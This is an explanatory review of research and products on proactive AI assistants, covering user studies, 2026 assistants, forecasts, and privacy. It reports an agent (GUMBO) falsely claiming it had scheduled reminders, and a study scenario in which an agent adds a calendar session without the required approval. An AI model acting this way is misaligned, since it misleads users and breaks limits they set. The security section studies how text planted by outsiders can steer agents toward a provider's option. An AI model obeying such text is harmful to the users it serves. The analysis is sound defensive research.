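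The participants rated 25% of the suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale of quality. Another 21% were promising, but GUMBO failed to carry them out. For example, it reported to one participant that it had scheduled reminders, although it had no access to the notification system. It also proposed tasks that people had already finished or were about to finish.

GUMBO's best suggestions met needs that participants had not expressed. One participant received a plan for moving house that accounted for a roommate, a budget and a moving date, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English. Another, who had never worked out how to turn on Gmail notifications, got a step-by-step guide. A third had been putting off a podcast that an adviser had recommended. GUMBO's notes on how the podcast related to the participant's research were poor, but the reminder led the participant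 to listen to it and then work for hours. This suggestion would have been counted as a failure if only the accuracy of the notes had been scored.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a screen-watching agent can find needs its user has not noticed or acted on. However, all five participants knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance. The study did not compare GUMBO with an assistant that waits for requests, or measure whether it saved people time. Two participants wanted to keep using GUMBO, with some changes to which statements it showed them. Another found its statements about personal struggles judgemental.

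### Ignoring suggestions and still liking the assistant

In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) logged how often people used unrequested suggestions. Sixteen employees of a large software company used a text editor with AI "partners" for a week. Participants could define each partner's role, the events that should trigger it and the conditions under which it should help. One partner supplied facts about the Indian market when the user wrote about India. The partners therefore already had a description of the help their users might want, which made their task easier than inferring a goal from the screen alone.

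When a trigger occurred, a language model read the draft and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes, then selected zero to two partners. Each partner appeared as a small tag beside the text, and the tag faded after 15 seconds if the writer ignored it. Clicking the tag opened a short comment on what the writer seemed to be doing, along with a question, such as which tennis player's training routine might illustrate the point. The writer could discuss the suggestion or ask the partner to edit the text.

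The partners made 1,100 suggestions in 66 writing sessions, or about one a minute. Participants ignored 58% of them, read 20% without asking for an edit, and asked the AI to edit the text after the remaining 22%. They kept 84% of the text it produced. At the end of each session, they rated the support an average of 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness.

Participants said the tags were easy to ignore because they were small, stayed outside the text and disappeared by themselves, so a high share of ignored suggestions does not mean that people find an assistant annoying. They also preferred questions to directions because questions left them feeling in control, but one participant pointed out that a question is little use to someone who doesn't know enough to answer it. The ratings do not show whether the writing improved. The study had no comparison group, and all participants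 already used AI for writing daily or weekly.

Participants also gave favourable ratings to an assistant that monitors the user's surroundings. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for smart glasses that uses images, sound, movement and location to offer help, such as the time of the next bus. It is separate from *ProAgentBench*, the benchmark of computer use. Twenty people wore the prototype to collect data and later rated the help that several systems generated from those recordings.

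More than 85% of participants agreed that ProAgent's help was well timed, and 75% found it useful. Three quarters said it did not intrude, and the rest were neutral. 85% were positive about the experience and willing to use the system in daily life. Participants rated ProAgent above three alternatives, some of which offered help whenever a relevant object came into view. One responded to an advertisement in the subway while the user was looking at a phone.

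Participants rated help generated from recordings, so their ratings don't measure how they would react to repeated interruptions in a busy week. Before seeing any suggestions, they had marked the moments when they would want help. They sometimes accepted a suggestion at a moment they had left unmarked, such as a reminder to move after a long period of sitting. A test that counts every suggestion at an unmarked moment as a false alarm can therefore understate how useful an agent is.

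Participants also disliked being asked whether they needed help, and preferred to be told an arrival time or a price. A question gives users more control, but they have to answer it. The writers in Zhang and colleagues' study welcomed questions because they were still developing their ideas, whereas someone walking to a bus stop mainly needs to know when the bus is coming.

### Effects on accuracy and time

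*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether proactive help improves performance. Thirty-two people answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. A sensor on two fingers measured the skin's electrical activity, which changes with mental arousal, and software tracked hesitations and changes of direction in their mouse movements. When a score based on these signals passed a threshold, a window offered help. Participants who accepted could select the part of the question that confused them, and a language model explained it.

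Each person answered three blocks of 20 questions with this help, in random order. In the well-timed block, the system lowered the threshold when someone answered wrongly without having been offered help, so that help would come sooner. It raised the threshold when someone declined help and answered correctly. The researchers reversed these adjustments in the mistimed block and randomised them in the third. The same language model supplied the explanations in all three blocks.

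| Average result per block | Well-timed | Random | Mistimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Offers of help | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Offers accepted | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Minutes taken | 17.7 | 14.6 | 18.4 |

Participants answered more accurately with well-timed help and reported less effort, but they did not finish significantly faster. The 21% improvement in accuracy reported in the abstract is the difference between the 62% they scored with this help and the 41% they scored in a calibration block. Everyone did that block first, so practice may account for part of the difference. Accuracy was seven percentage points higher than with randomly timed help, or about 1.4 more correct answers in 20.

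Even that gain may not come entirely from timing, because people accepted about three more explanations in the well-timed block than in the random one and so received more help. The system also adjusted its threshold according to whether each answer was correct. An agent that watches two friends plan a dinner has no correct answers from which to learn that it should have spoken sooner.

The experiment had no condition in which people could press a button to request help, so it does not show that proactive help is better than help on request. Liu and colleagues argue that many people would not use such a button. They cite earlier survey research in which often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional clarifications.

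*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compared a programming assistant that responds only to prompts with two proactive versions. One of these, Codellaborator, adds separate side chats and visual cues to the agent's activity. Across 857 exchanges, programmers needed significantly less time to interpret what the AI had done when it was proactive. They did not spend significantly less time telling it what they wanted, although in interviews they said the prompt-only version took the most effort to communicate with.

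The programmers felt more productive and efficient with proactive help, but they also felt more disrupted. Codellaborator's cues and side chats may have caused some of the disruption. The timings cover only individual exchanges with the assistant, so they do not show whether people finished their programs sooner or made fewer errors. A programmer could easily save a few seconds reading a suggestion and then need a minute to get back to the original problem.

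### When an interruption is worth making

Researchers have studied the harmful effects of interruptions since long before language models. Bailey, Konstan and Carlis examined how interruptions affect performance, annoyance and anxiety in 2000 and 2001, and Czerwinski, Cutrell and Horvitz studied the timing and relevance of instant messages in 2000. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this research that good moments to interrupt often come at natural breaks in activity, and that people tend to find interruptions less disruptive when they have just finished a task or part of one. They based two of their three triggers, a pause in typing and the end of a sentence, on these findings. The third trigger was selecting some text and then waiting.

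| What triggered the suggestion | Suggestions | Ignored | Read only | Led to a request for an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause in typing | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| The end of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

People ignored suggestions most often after a pause. A writer who stops typing may be stuck or may be concentrating on what to say next, so a pause is weak evidence that the person needs help and may be a bad time to interrupt. Selecting text was the most successful trigger and the one closest to a request.

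Suggestions take attention even when writers reject them. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) drew on 19 interviews and 1,291 sessions of writing with AI, and found that reading and judging suggestions takes away from writers' development of their own ideas. A log that records a rejected suggestion as a single click does not capture this effect.

An agent can avoid the interruption by preparing work for later. Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals, all regular users of language models, to judge written scenarios about when an agent should do such work. In one, a user has ten points left of a limited AI allowance and needs eight to finish a job application. The agent could use six points now to write up the user's work history for the next application, or it could do this overnight, after the allowance renews, and have the result ready at seven in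 the morning.

Across three scenarios of this kind, participants would accept correct help that competed with the current task in 26.7% of cases. They would accept help prepared while the user was away in 97.8% of cases, even if it needed correction. They were willing to spend an average of 20 minutes on the corrections.

These two figures overstate how much people mind being interrupted. The immediate help also used up something the current task needed, so even someone who doesn't mind interruptions had good reason to refuse it. The question about imperfect work also favored acceptance, because participants were asked whether they would use the draft or produce the material themselves.

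Another comparison isolates the effect of attention better, because immediate help needed only ten minutes of review, took no resources from the current task and threatened no deadline. Participants still preferred to receive the help later in 64.4% of cases. One participant who preferred immediate help explained that an agent working overnight might take a wrong direction with nobody there to correct it. Most people therefore seem to value uninterrupted time, but a sizeable minority would rather supervise the work, so an agent that always defers its help would suit them less well.

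### Losing trust and giving up control

Oh and colleagues used the same group to study what happens when an agent does the right task but goes further than the user wanted, or not as far. In one scenario, a user takes a language class and tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking and tells the user afterward. The session covers the right material and doesn't conflict with anything.

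Participants read four such week-long histories and rated their trust from 1 to 5 on days two, four and seven. The agent's work was always correct, so only its intervention depth varied.

| Change between two ratings | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| From the depth the user wanted to the wrong depth | −1.86 |
| From the wrong depth to the one the user wanted | +1.27 |
| The wanted depth both times | +0.17 |
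| The wrong depth both times | −0.44 |

In the history where the agent made one such mistake and then behaved as asked, trust ended at 3.43, one point below its initial 4.43. Participants rated the agent's last action as highly appropriate (4.71 out of 5), so their lower trust came from the earlier mistake. Proactive agents have more opportunities to make this kind of mistake than reactive ones, because they start work that nobody requested.

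Participants objected more to an agent that acted without permission than to one that asked too often. When the user required approval, 68.3% of choices favoured an agent that asked first but left out a detail over one that produced complete work without permission. When the user had fully delegated the task, only 15.0% favoured an agent that acted as instructed but left out a detail over one that produced complete work but asked unnecessarily. This makes the overcautious agents in Proactivity-Gym less worrying than ones that act without permission. However, one participant stopped trusting an agent that kept asking after the user had told it not to.

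These changes might be larger or smaller in daily use. The scenario repeated the user's instruction shortly before the agent broke it, and the rating page reminded participants of their earlier score. Both would make the change in behaviour hard to miss. In daily use, people might care more because the calendar is their own, or they might not notice that an agent had skipped a confirmation. Two of the five people who used GUMBO in their daily lives sometimes forgot that it was running.

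Some people also hand over more control than they intended. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 30 of the 32 participants did not find the help disruptive, and 22 said they preferred the system to take the initiative. But several came to expect help and waited for it. One kept waiting during a block in which the system often stayed silent, and another became frustrated when no offer came. A reactive assistant doesn't create this problem, because its users know they have to ask.

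The writers were more guarded. They let the AI write when they already knew what they wanted to say, but were reluctant to use text from partners meant to challenge their thinking. Three warned that offering to write the text after every suggestion could make people dependent on the AI or narrow their ideas too early. One avoided the button for writing the text and asked for further suggestions instead. GUMBO handled a similar preference well. It offered a participant who enjoys planning trips ideas for adjusting a honeymoon and left the rest of the plan alone.

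Zhang and colleagues' deployment and the trial of GUMBO each lasted a week or less, which is too short to show whether regular users gradually stop noticing problems for themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest following writers for longer to measure changes in their skill, confidence and dependence on the partners. Such a study would also need a comparison group using an equally capable assistant that waits for requests, since people can become dependent on that too.

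## Assistants in use and forecasts about them

In the second half of 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic began offering proactive assistants. Like the agents in the studies, these products try to infer goals the user has not stated, but they rely mainly on e-mail, calendars and other connected accounts instead of the screen.

### The Office Assistant

The best-known early attempt at a proactive assistant was Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated character that most people remember as the paperclip Clippy. It arrived with Office 97 and offered tips unasked. If someone typed "Dear" and a name, for example, it offered to help write a letter. Microsoft switched it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

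The Assistant grew out of Lumière, a project in which Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research modelled what a person using a spreadsheet might need. Their prototype combined the user's recent actions with a lasting profile of the user's skills to estimate the probability that the user wanted help. The team reported in 1998 that the product, by contrast, used fairly simple rules to decide when to show a tip, considered only a small set of recent actions and kept no lasting profile.

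These omissions may explain why people grew tired of the Assistant. A greeting makes it very likely that someone is writing a letter, but gives little indication of whether they want help. Without a profile, the Assistant couldn't tell a beginner from someone who had written hundreds of letters. The character itself may also have annoyed people, even when its advice was sound.

Later products were less obtrusive. Google Now, launched in 2012, showed cards with information such as the travel time to work. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI released in September 2025, did research overnight and presented the results in the morning. Both gave users information and left them to act on it.

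### The assistants of 2026

The current wave began with agents that people set up themselves, such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through ordinary chat apps. It also runs at timed intervals to check whether anything needs doing. In March 2026, Anthropic let subscribers use their phones to direct Claude on their computers. The trade publication CIO Dive described this as the latest in a series of agent pilots since OpenClaw's release.

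In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026), an investor and blogger, gives more credit to Instinct, a start-up's assistant that messaged people from the outset to tell them what it could do. Siegler thinks this solves the problem that people who can ask an assistant for anything may not think of anything to ask. This adds to the case for anticipation, because users can be unaware of what an agent can do as well as of what they need.

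Meta released its assistant, Muse, in mid-September. Siegler tested both Muse and OpenAI's Dots, and writes that such assistants monitor the user's inbox, calendar and to-do list, send reminders and sometimes propose an action. In one case, an assistant reminded Siegler to answer a message by the deadline it stated. In another, an assistant found linked e-mails relevant to a question in a thread, a search that would have taken Siegler many minutes. Maes described a similar e-mail reminder in 1997.

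OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September as a competitor to Muse, according to the Axios article *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". The Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins. Users can reach a dot through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams.

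OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, gives examples of unrequested help. In one, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. Without being asked, it checks the shop's price-match policy and suggests a refund request, which it starts only once the user approves.

Claude Duet, which Anthropic announced on 21 October, sends a short brief each morning about the most important items in the user's connected apps. It monitors those apps during the day and sends a message only when something needs attention. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the model judges what needs the user and what can wait. Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf, and an automated classifier screens its actions for steps the user didn't ask for.

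| Assistant | What it watches | What it does unasked | Approval | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Inbox, calendar and to-do list | Sends reminders and sometimes proposes an action | The user decides on proposed actions | Public since September 2026 |
| Dots | Apps the user has connected | Looks for savings, schedule conflicts and other ways to help | The user approves steps such as a refund request | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans |
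| Claude Duet | Apps the user has connected | Sends a morning brief and messages during the day | Duet checks before acting for the user | Research preview, with a waitlist for US Pro and Max subscribers |

Google also has such an assistant, Gemini Spark. Siegler was surprised that Google was not first, because it already holds many people's mail and calendars and would not have to persuade them to connect these to a new service.

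All these assistants also carry out ordinary requests, and some features that look proactive are closer to reminders. For example, OpenAI lets some ChatGPT users create a task that runs whenever a new Gmail or Slack message arrives. Because the user has already chosen both the task and the trigger, the task is not necessarily proactive in Tang and colleagues' sense.

### Why accounts come before screens

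The descriptions of Muse, Dots and Duet support the view that the first wave works mainly from connected accounts. The evidence for Muse is thinner because it comes from Siegler's short account of what these assistants monitor. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) gives more detail about Dots. A new dot can use only its own cloud computer and the plugins the user has allowed, and it asks if a task requires more. The user can let it operate a Mac, but only one at a time, and the ChatGPT app must be open there.

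Agents that can operate a screen often try other methods first. When Claude works on a subscriber's computer, it first looks for a connector to a service such as Gmail, Google Drive or Slack, according to CIO Dive. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe how Claude can instead point, click and navigate what is on the screen.

Accounts are useful to an agent that has to notice things by itself because they supply text, which models handled much better than screenshots in ProactiveMobile. They also keep receiving information when the user is away from the device.

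Using accounts also gives the agent fewer chances to be wrong. Suppose someone spends eight hours at a screen in a day and receives 40 messages. An agent that checks the screen once a minute makes 480 decisions, while an agent that runs only when a message arrives makes 40. If each raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the user needs nothing, the first bothers the user needlessly about 24 times a day and the second about twice. LookOut limited its decisions in the same way. Duet's morning brief also reduces the harm of each false alarm, since the user can skip an item in a list, but it comes too late for urgent needs.

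### OpenAI's move away from screenshots

OpenAI has also tried watching the screen. On 20 April 2026 it released Chronicle, a memory feature for its coding agent Codex, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex, a Recall-like memory feature for developers*. Chronicle recorded the Mac's screen in the background. AI agents turned the recordings into written summaries that Codex could consult later, so a user could refer to an error message without pasting it into the chat. The preview was open only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers who switched it on.

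Chronicle often used the screen only to see what the user was working on. OpenAI's *Chronicle* explains that if a file, Slack thread or Google Doc was the better source, Codex used the recording to identify it and then read it directly. This avoids relying on models to read exact details from screenshots, which they often get wrong.

In August, OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, less than four months after Chronicle's release. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* reports that the new feature records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. OpenAI (2026) says in its release notes that the feature takes no screenshots or screen recordings. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had warned that Chronicle quickly used up subscribers' usage limits, which may have contributed to the change.

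Both features mainly make requests easier, so neither is a fully proactive agent. They address the argument from effort but not the argument from unnoticed needs. In an OpenAI example of Computer History, a user can ask ChatGPT to find the planning document from the day before. However, ChatGPT may also suggest automating a workflow that the user keeps repeating. It doesn't have to guess a new goal in that case, because the user has already pursued this one several times. But it still has to choose the right moment to make the suggestion, which was difficult for the systems tested in *PersonalAlign*.

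### What connected accounts miss

An agent that reads accounts and an agent that watches the screen find different needs. The table compares what each could observe.

| Evidence of a need | Agent with connected accounts | Agent that watches the screen |
|---|---|---|
| An e-mail confirms the restaurant booking for the wrong day | Sees it on arrival | Sees it if the user opens the e-mail |
| Two friends agree in a chat to have dinner | Sees it if the chat app is connected | Sees it while the chat is open |
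| The user looks up the restaurant in a map app | Usually misses it | Sees it |
| A novice cannot find a menu in an image editor | Misses it | Sees the signs, but may misread them |
| A television that the user bought gets cheaper | Can find it from the receipt and the shop's website | Sees it only if the user visits the shop's website |

Assistants gain access to more information as companies connect more apps. In August, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search iMessage, SMS and RCS conversations and draft replies, so an assistant can read the two friends' chat without a screenshot. But Fortune (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the plugin reads messages only when the user explicitly asks. It could help with the request "book the place we just agreed on", but it would not detect the dinner plan unprompted.

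Connected accounts are unlikely to replace the screen as a source of evidence about how someone is working, because repeated clicks, hesitation and wandering through menus appear only on the device. Models interpreted these signs poorly in *GUIDE*, so they often miss the needs for which watching the screen has the clearest advantage. Apps without a plugin are an easier case, because the agent only needs to read what the user has opened.

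OpenAI's own examples also avoid the hardest part of guessing a goal. Nearly everyone who has bought a television would like $300 back, so a dot can assume that goal from the start and watch only for the price to fall. Few people want two appointments at the same time. In the model of hidden goals, the agent starts with a strong belief about the goal and needs to learn little from the user's behaviour. The two friends, however, might want a booking, a calendar entry or nothing, and an agent can't tell which from general knowledge of what people want.

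This choice of tasks probably makes the assistants more useful than the scores on recorded screens suggest. Tests that compare suggestions with what users did would also undervalue a suggestion about a price drop, as they undervalue suggestions about other needs that users have not noticed. However, OpenAI's examples are advertisements and do not show how often a dot finds something worth the user's attention.

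### Popularity and early reviews

Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch, according to Siegler, who takes this as a sign that the trend will last. A high rank means that people are downloading the app more than most others. It doesn't show how many people still use Muse after a month, how many have connected their e-mail or how many of its suggestions they accept.

Figures for whole companies are even less informative. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users, which covers far more than Dots. Access to Dots has grown quickly. By 2 December, they were available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and two Business plans, and OpenAI had switched them on by default for Enterprise customers. Because of that default, a count of accounts with access would include people who have never used a dot.

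Duet is at an earlier stage. Only paying subscribers can join its waitlist, as CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026) also reported. Anthropic's release notes listed no wider release up to 6 November.

Early reviewers liked what they tried. Voorhees used his dot more and more in its first days, and found that it asked for access at natural points without annoying him. He complained that he could have only one dot, that he couldn't search its long conversation, and that connecting a second Mac was awkward. These complaints are about managing an assistant's work and don't show how often it offers unneeded help.

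The unrequested messages impress Siegler almost daily, and he thinks that even five minutes saved per task adds up. He did not measure that figure, and two technology writers using a product in its first weeks are a poor sample of its users. Siegler also says that most people still have no idea what to do with these assistants. He expects users to switch them off if the suggestions become too frequent or show that the assistant knows too much about their lives, but he thinks Muse and Dots have struck a good balance so far.

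The companies could test that belief with their own records. The shares of suggestions that people open, accept and dismiss would show whether the assistants bother them, and the share of people who turn off unrequested messages after a month would show whether they tolerate the messages. To find out whether the help saves time, a company would also need a randomised trial of the kind Tang and colleagues propose.

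### Altman's six-month forecast

In an August 2026 interview with Cory Levy, founder of the start-up programme Z Fellows, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, imagined an assistant much closer to the screen-watching agents in the research. It would follow the user's computer activity, meetings and calls. While the user writes a sales e-mail, it could suggest improvements based on the customer's history. It could also point out a possible mistake or offer to take over a task, but it would act only with authorisation.

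News outlets reported the forecast in two forms. The Indian news agency IANS wrote on 19 August, in *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026), that such a version of ChatGPT "could be unveiled within 6 months". Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says ChatGPT Could Track Computer Activity, Meetings Within Six Months* reported that Altman expected a genuinely useful version in that time. A stage demonstration would satisfy the first wording but not the second. Six months from the IANS report is about 19 February 2027.

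OpenAI does not appear to have released such an assistant by early December 2026, but it has released several of the parts.

| Part of the forecast | OpenAI's products by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follows activity on the computer | Partly: Computer History logs clicks and typing in selected apps, but doesn't capture the screen |
| Listens to meetings and calls | Computer History excludes the microphone and system audio |
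| Reads messages, e-mail and documents | Yes, through plugins that the user connects |
| Suggests things without a request | Yes, through Dots, mainly from connected apps |
| Carries out authorised tasks | Yes, through Dots |

The forecast is therefore still open. OpenAI could plausibly announce a combined product by February, since it already has a log of computer activity and an assistant that makes suggestions. That product might not literally watch the screen, because OpenAI had replaced Chronicle's screenshots with Computer History less than a week before IANS reported the interview. A fair scorer should accept a continuous record of clicks and typing only if the assistant uses it to offer help while the user is working, and not if the assistant only searches it when asked.

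Usefulness is harder to judge. Altman told Levy that "we're only one model generation away from this actually being incredibly useful". GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI featured at its conference in September, may be the generation he meant. A better model would mainly improve the quality of suggestions, but an assistant must also avoid unnecessary comments, such as one on every sales e-mail. Stronger models have not reliably been better at this in the tests on recorded screens. An announcement by February therefore looks much more likely than an assistant that most users would want to leave running all day.

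### Earlier predictions

Bill Gates made a more general forecast in November 2023. He wrote that within five years people would tell a single agent what they wanted and no longer need different apps for different tasks, and that agents would make suggestions before anyone asked. Three years into that period, Dots and Muse already make such suggestions to their users, but they have not replaced separate apps, since they still depend on the user's existing mail, calendar and shopping services.

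By May 2026, Anthropic's Cat Wu had told TechCrunch that proactivity was the next major step for AI, according to the website AI Productivity. Anthropic announced Duet within about half a year. Wu was right about the direction of the industry, but she, like Altman, works for a company that could make such a prediction come true. Such forecasts by executives are better evidence of what their companies plan to build than of whether people will want it.

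AI Productivity added that proactive AI works only when it is right more often than it is annoying. Taken literally, this means a precision above 50%. By Horvitz's rule, this threshold is too strict for an item in a morning brief, which the user can easily skip, and far too lenient for a purchase that the user cannot cancel.

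## Privacy and security of an assistant that watches the screen

An agent that infers goals from the screen needs wider access than one that reads connected accounts, because any screen might reveal a need. In the hour before the two friends settle on a restaurant, the user might type a password, open a test result from a clinic and read a family argument in a group chat. An agent told to book a table could skip all of that, but a proactive agent has to look at it before deciding what is relevant. It also reads the friend's messages, although the friend never agreed to this and may not know that the agent exists.

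An agent that infers the user's goal from the screen, rather than from an instruction, reads the user's words alongside messages, advertisements and web pages that other people wrote. A stranger who can put text on the screen can therefore influence which goal the agent infers.

### Microsoft Recall

Recall is a Windows 11 feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets users search their past activity. It collects the kind of record that a screen-watching agent would need, although it doesn't offer help unasked.

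Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024. The first version stored its data on the user's computer without encrypting it. RubicOnline reports that in June, the Swiss security researcher Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall, a tool that extracted this data automatically. Microsoft withdrew the feature and rebuilt it. According to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft's Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul*, the new version encrypts the data, requires the user to sign in through Windows Hello, filters out sensitive content such as financial information, and is off by default. Microsoft released it in April 2025.

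In March 2026 Hagenah released a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. According to TechSpot, it waits for the user to authenticate and then reads the data that Windows has unlocked, without breaking the encryption or bypassing the sign-in. PC Gamer quotes Hagenah as saying that "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early." Microsoft replied that this is expected behaviour and not a vulnerability, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*.

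Microsoft has a point, because malicious software running under a signed-in user's account can usually read much of what that user can. But Recall gives such software more to steal, because its screenshots could preserve a message that the sender has deleted or a medical result that the user viewed once in a browser.

The OECD lists the finding in its database of AI incidents as *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul* (2026). An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD is not a regulator, so the entry doesn't establish whether continuous screen capture is lawful.

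The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, from September 2026, reported that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers can run Recall. In November, *Windows 11* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten, reported that Microsoft apparently plans to release it more widely after making some changes.

Microsoft is also testing an alternative, Project Pantheon, in which users save selected content and search it later. It does not record the screen automatically (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) adds that it runs in the cloud and has no launch date. This design avoids capturing irrelevant screens, but it would be a poor basis for anticipating users' goals, since people are unlikely to save evidence of a need they haven't noticed.

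### What a model can learn from screenshots

Even when the record is secure, whoever runs the model can learn about the user from it. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a provider could learn from the screenshots from a phone agent doing ordinary tasks. It notes that providers may keep such data for up to 30 days by default to monitor abuse, and sometimes longer.

The researchers invented 50 users, each with 25 attributes covering identity, social life, habits, health and money. They planted details about these users in 320 recordings from 16 Android apps. A recording has about 11 screenshots and seven to ten planted details. Five models then listed the private details they saw and assembled a profile of the user.

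GPT-5-mini did best, finding 74.7% of the details according to one figure in the paper and 82.5% according to another. It got about 70% of the profile attributes right. Its success rate was 83% for attributes that appear openly on the screen, such as a phone number, and 59% for those it had to infer. The weakest model reached 59% and 26%. Newer and larger models would probably infer more.

Many of the inferences that Cen and colleagues count as leakage also make a proactive agent useful. Their models infer someone's interests and income from order records and search history. GUMBO used the same kind of reasoning to infer that a wedding guest might need a suit. Whether such an inference helps or harms the user depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

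### When other people's words become the user's goal

Suppose the friends have agreed on a restaurant in a group chat, and a stranger in the group writes that everyone has moved to another place and somebody must pay a deposit. A reactive agent told to book the original restaurant can notice that the message conflicts with its instruction. A proactive agent has only the chat, so it might record "pay the deposit" as the predicted intent, although the user never agreed to it.

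In the model of hidden goals, the agent updates its belief about the user's goal when the user acts. A stranger's message on the screen is not an action by the user. If the agent treats it as one, it lets the stranger influence what it infers the user wants. The same mistake can happen without an attack. A friend's enthusiasm for an expensive restaurant shows what the friend wants, and the user may only be replying politely.

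*Not an A11y* (2026), a study of attacks on phone agents, recommends treating text from the agent's surroundings as untrusted data unless the user explicitly authorises it. That rule is hard to apply when there is no instruction, because the user has authorised nothing. The agent can't ignore other people's text either. If a friend writes "Saturday at seven?" and the user answers "yes", the agent needs the question to understand the answer. It has to use the friend's message as context without obeying it, and work out from the screenshot who wrote what.

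*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far outside text can steer proactive agents. A simulated user delegated to the agent a choice among three options, for example in shopping or travel. The provider of one option controlled only the material attached to that option and knew nothing about the user. The material was neutral in one condition, and in the other it contained instructions to promote the option and to justify it with whatever the agent knew about the user. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models took turns as the user.

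The table shows how often the user approved the provider's option in three environments: PARE, TGL (the graph-based system that Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested on ProactiveBench) and ProPerSim (a simulation of personalised recommendations).

| Environment | Neutral material | Steering material |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Part of the increase in PARE probably comes from better explanations. With neutral material, the agent almost never connected the option to the user's own needs, so the steered proposals were also more personal. In ProPerSim, the agent made that connection whenever it recommended the option, in both conditions, which makes the comparison fairer. Approvals there still more than doubled, mainly because the agent recommended the option twice as often.

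These users were simulated and had asked for help with a decision, and the agents read text instead of screenshots. The provider's option also always met the user's basic requirements. Wang and colleagues did not test an agent that watches a chat without any request, which might be easier to steer because it has less to check the text against.

### Filters, exclusion lists and confirmation

The main defences address different parts of the problem.

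| Defence | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering before storage or upload | Private details in the record | Details the filter misses, and the influence of other people's text |
| Exclusion lists | Everything in the listed apps | Private details in all other apps |
| Confirmation before action | Actions the user recognises as wrong | Data collection, and plausible offers that serve someone else |
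| Inference on the device | What the provider receives | Theft from the device, and the influence of other people's text |

Filtering has the most evidence. Cen and colleagues used a small model to find sensitive parts of each screenshot and blur them before upload. They compared rough masking of whole regions, masking of individual elements, and a version that left the elements needed for the task visible. The table shows how many profile attributes GPT-5-mini still recovered and how often UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that operates phones, chose the correct action.

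| Masking | Profile attributes recovered | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 86.2% |
| Sensitive regions | 57.9% | 62.7% |
| Individual sensitive elements | 45.1% | 71.8% |
| Individual elements, except those the task needs | 47.2% | 79.1% |

The paper's abstract reports up to 58% less profiling for about 8% lower performance, but these figures come from different versions of the masking. The 58% comes from the weakest model when the researchers masked all sensitive elements, which reduced correct actions by 15% to 20%. When they left the elements the task needed unmasked, correct actions fell by only 6% to 10%, but profiling fell by only 31% to 47%.

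*CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar filter designed to run on the phone. If the user asks the agent to send a beach photo to Bob, the filter identifies the app, person and item involved, then reveals matching content and hides other photos and conversations. On 28 tasks with planted private information, the filter reduced a weighted score for how much of that information could be inferred from successful runs from 0.766 to 0.268. Anonymising only the text reduced the score to just 0.752, because photos and other visual clues remained. On a broader set of 116 tasks, the agent completed 64 with the filter and 77 without it.

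Both of these filters work only when the task is known, and a proactive agent is still trying to discover it. The closest case in CAPED is an open-ended request, such as checking the latest order, for which the filter reveals relevant content throughout the matching app. A proactive agent would need equally broad access in every app where the user might need help. A stricter filter would remove some of the evidence the agent needs, just as privacy filtering left sensitive needs under-represented in *ProAgentBench*.

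An exclusion list is easier to understand, because the user names apps that the agent must never observe. It works well for a banking app or a password manager, but badly for a chat app that contains both the dinner plan and a friend's diagnosis, since excluding the app loses the plan and allowing it exposes the diagnosis. Private details also appear outside the app that holds them, for example in notifications and widgets. Lists can also be incomplete. CAPED classifies screens partly by app, and its prototype treats any context it does not recognise as public. Hiding unknown apps until the user allows them would be safer for privacy, but a new user's agent would then see very little.

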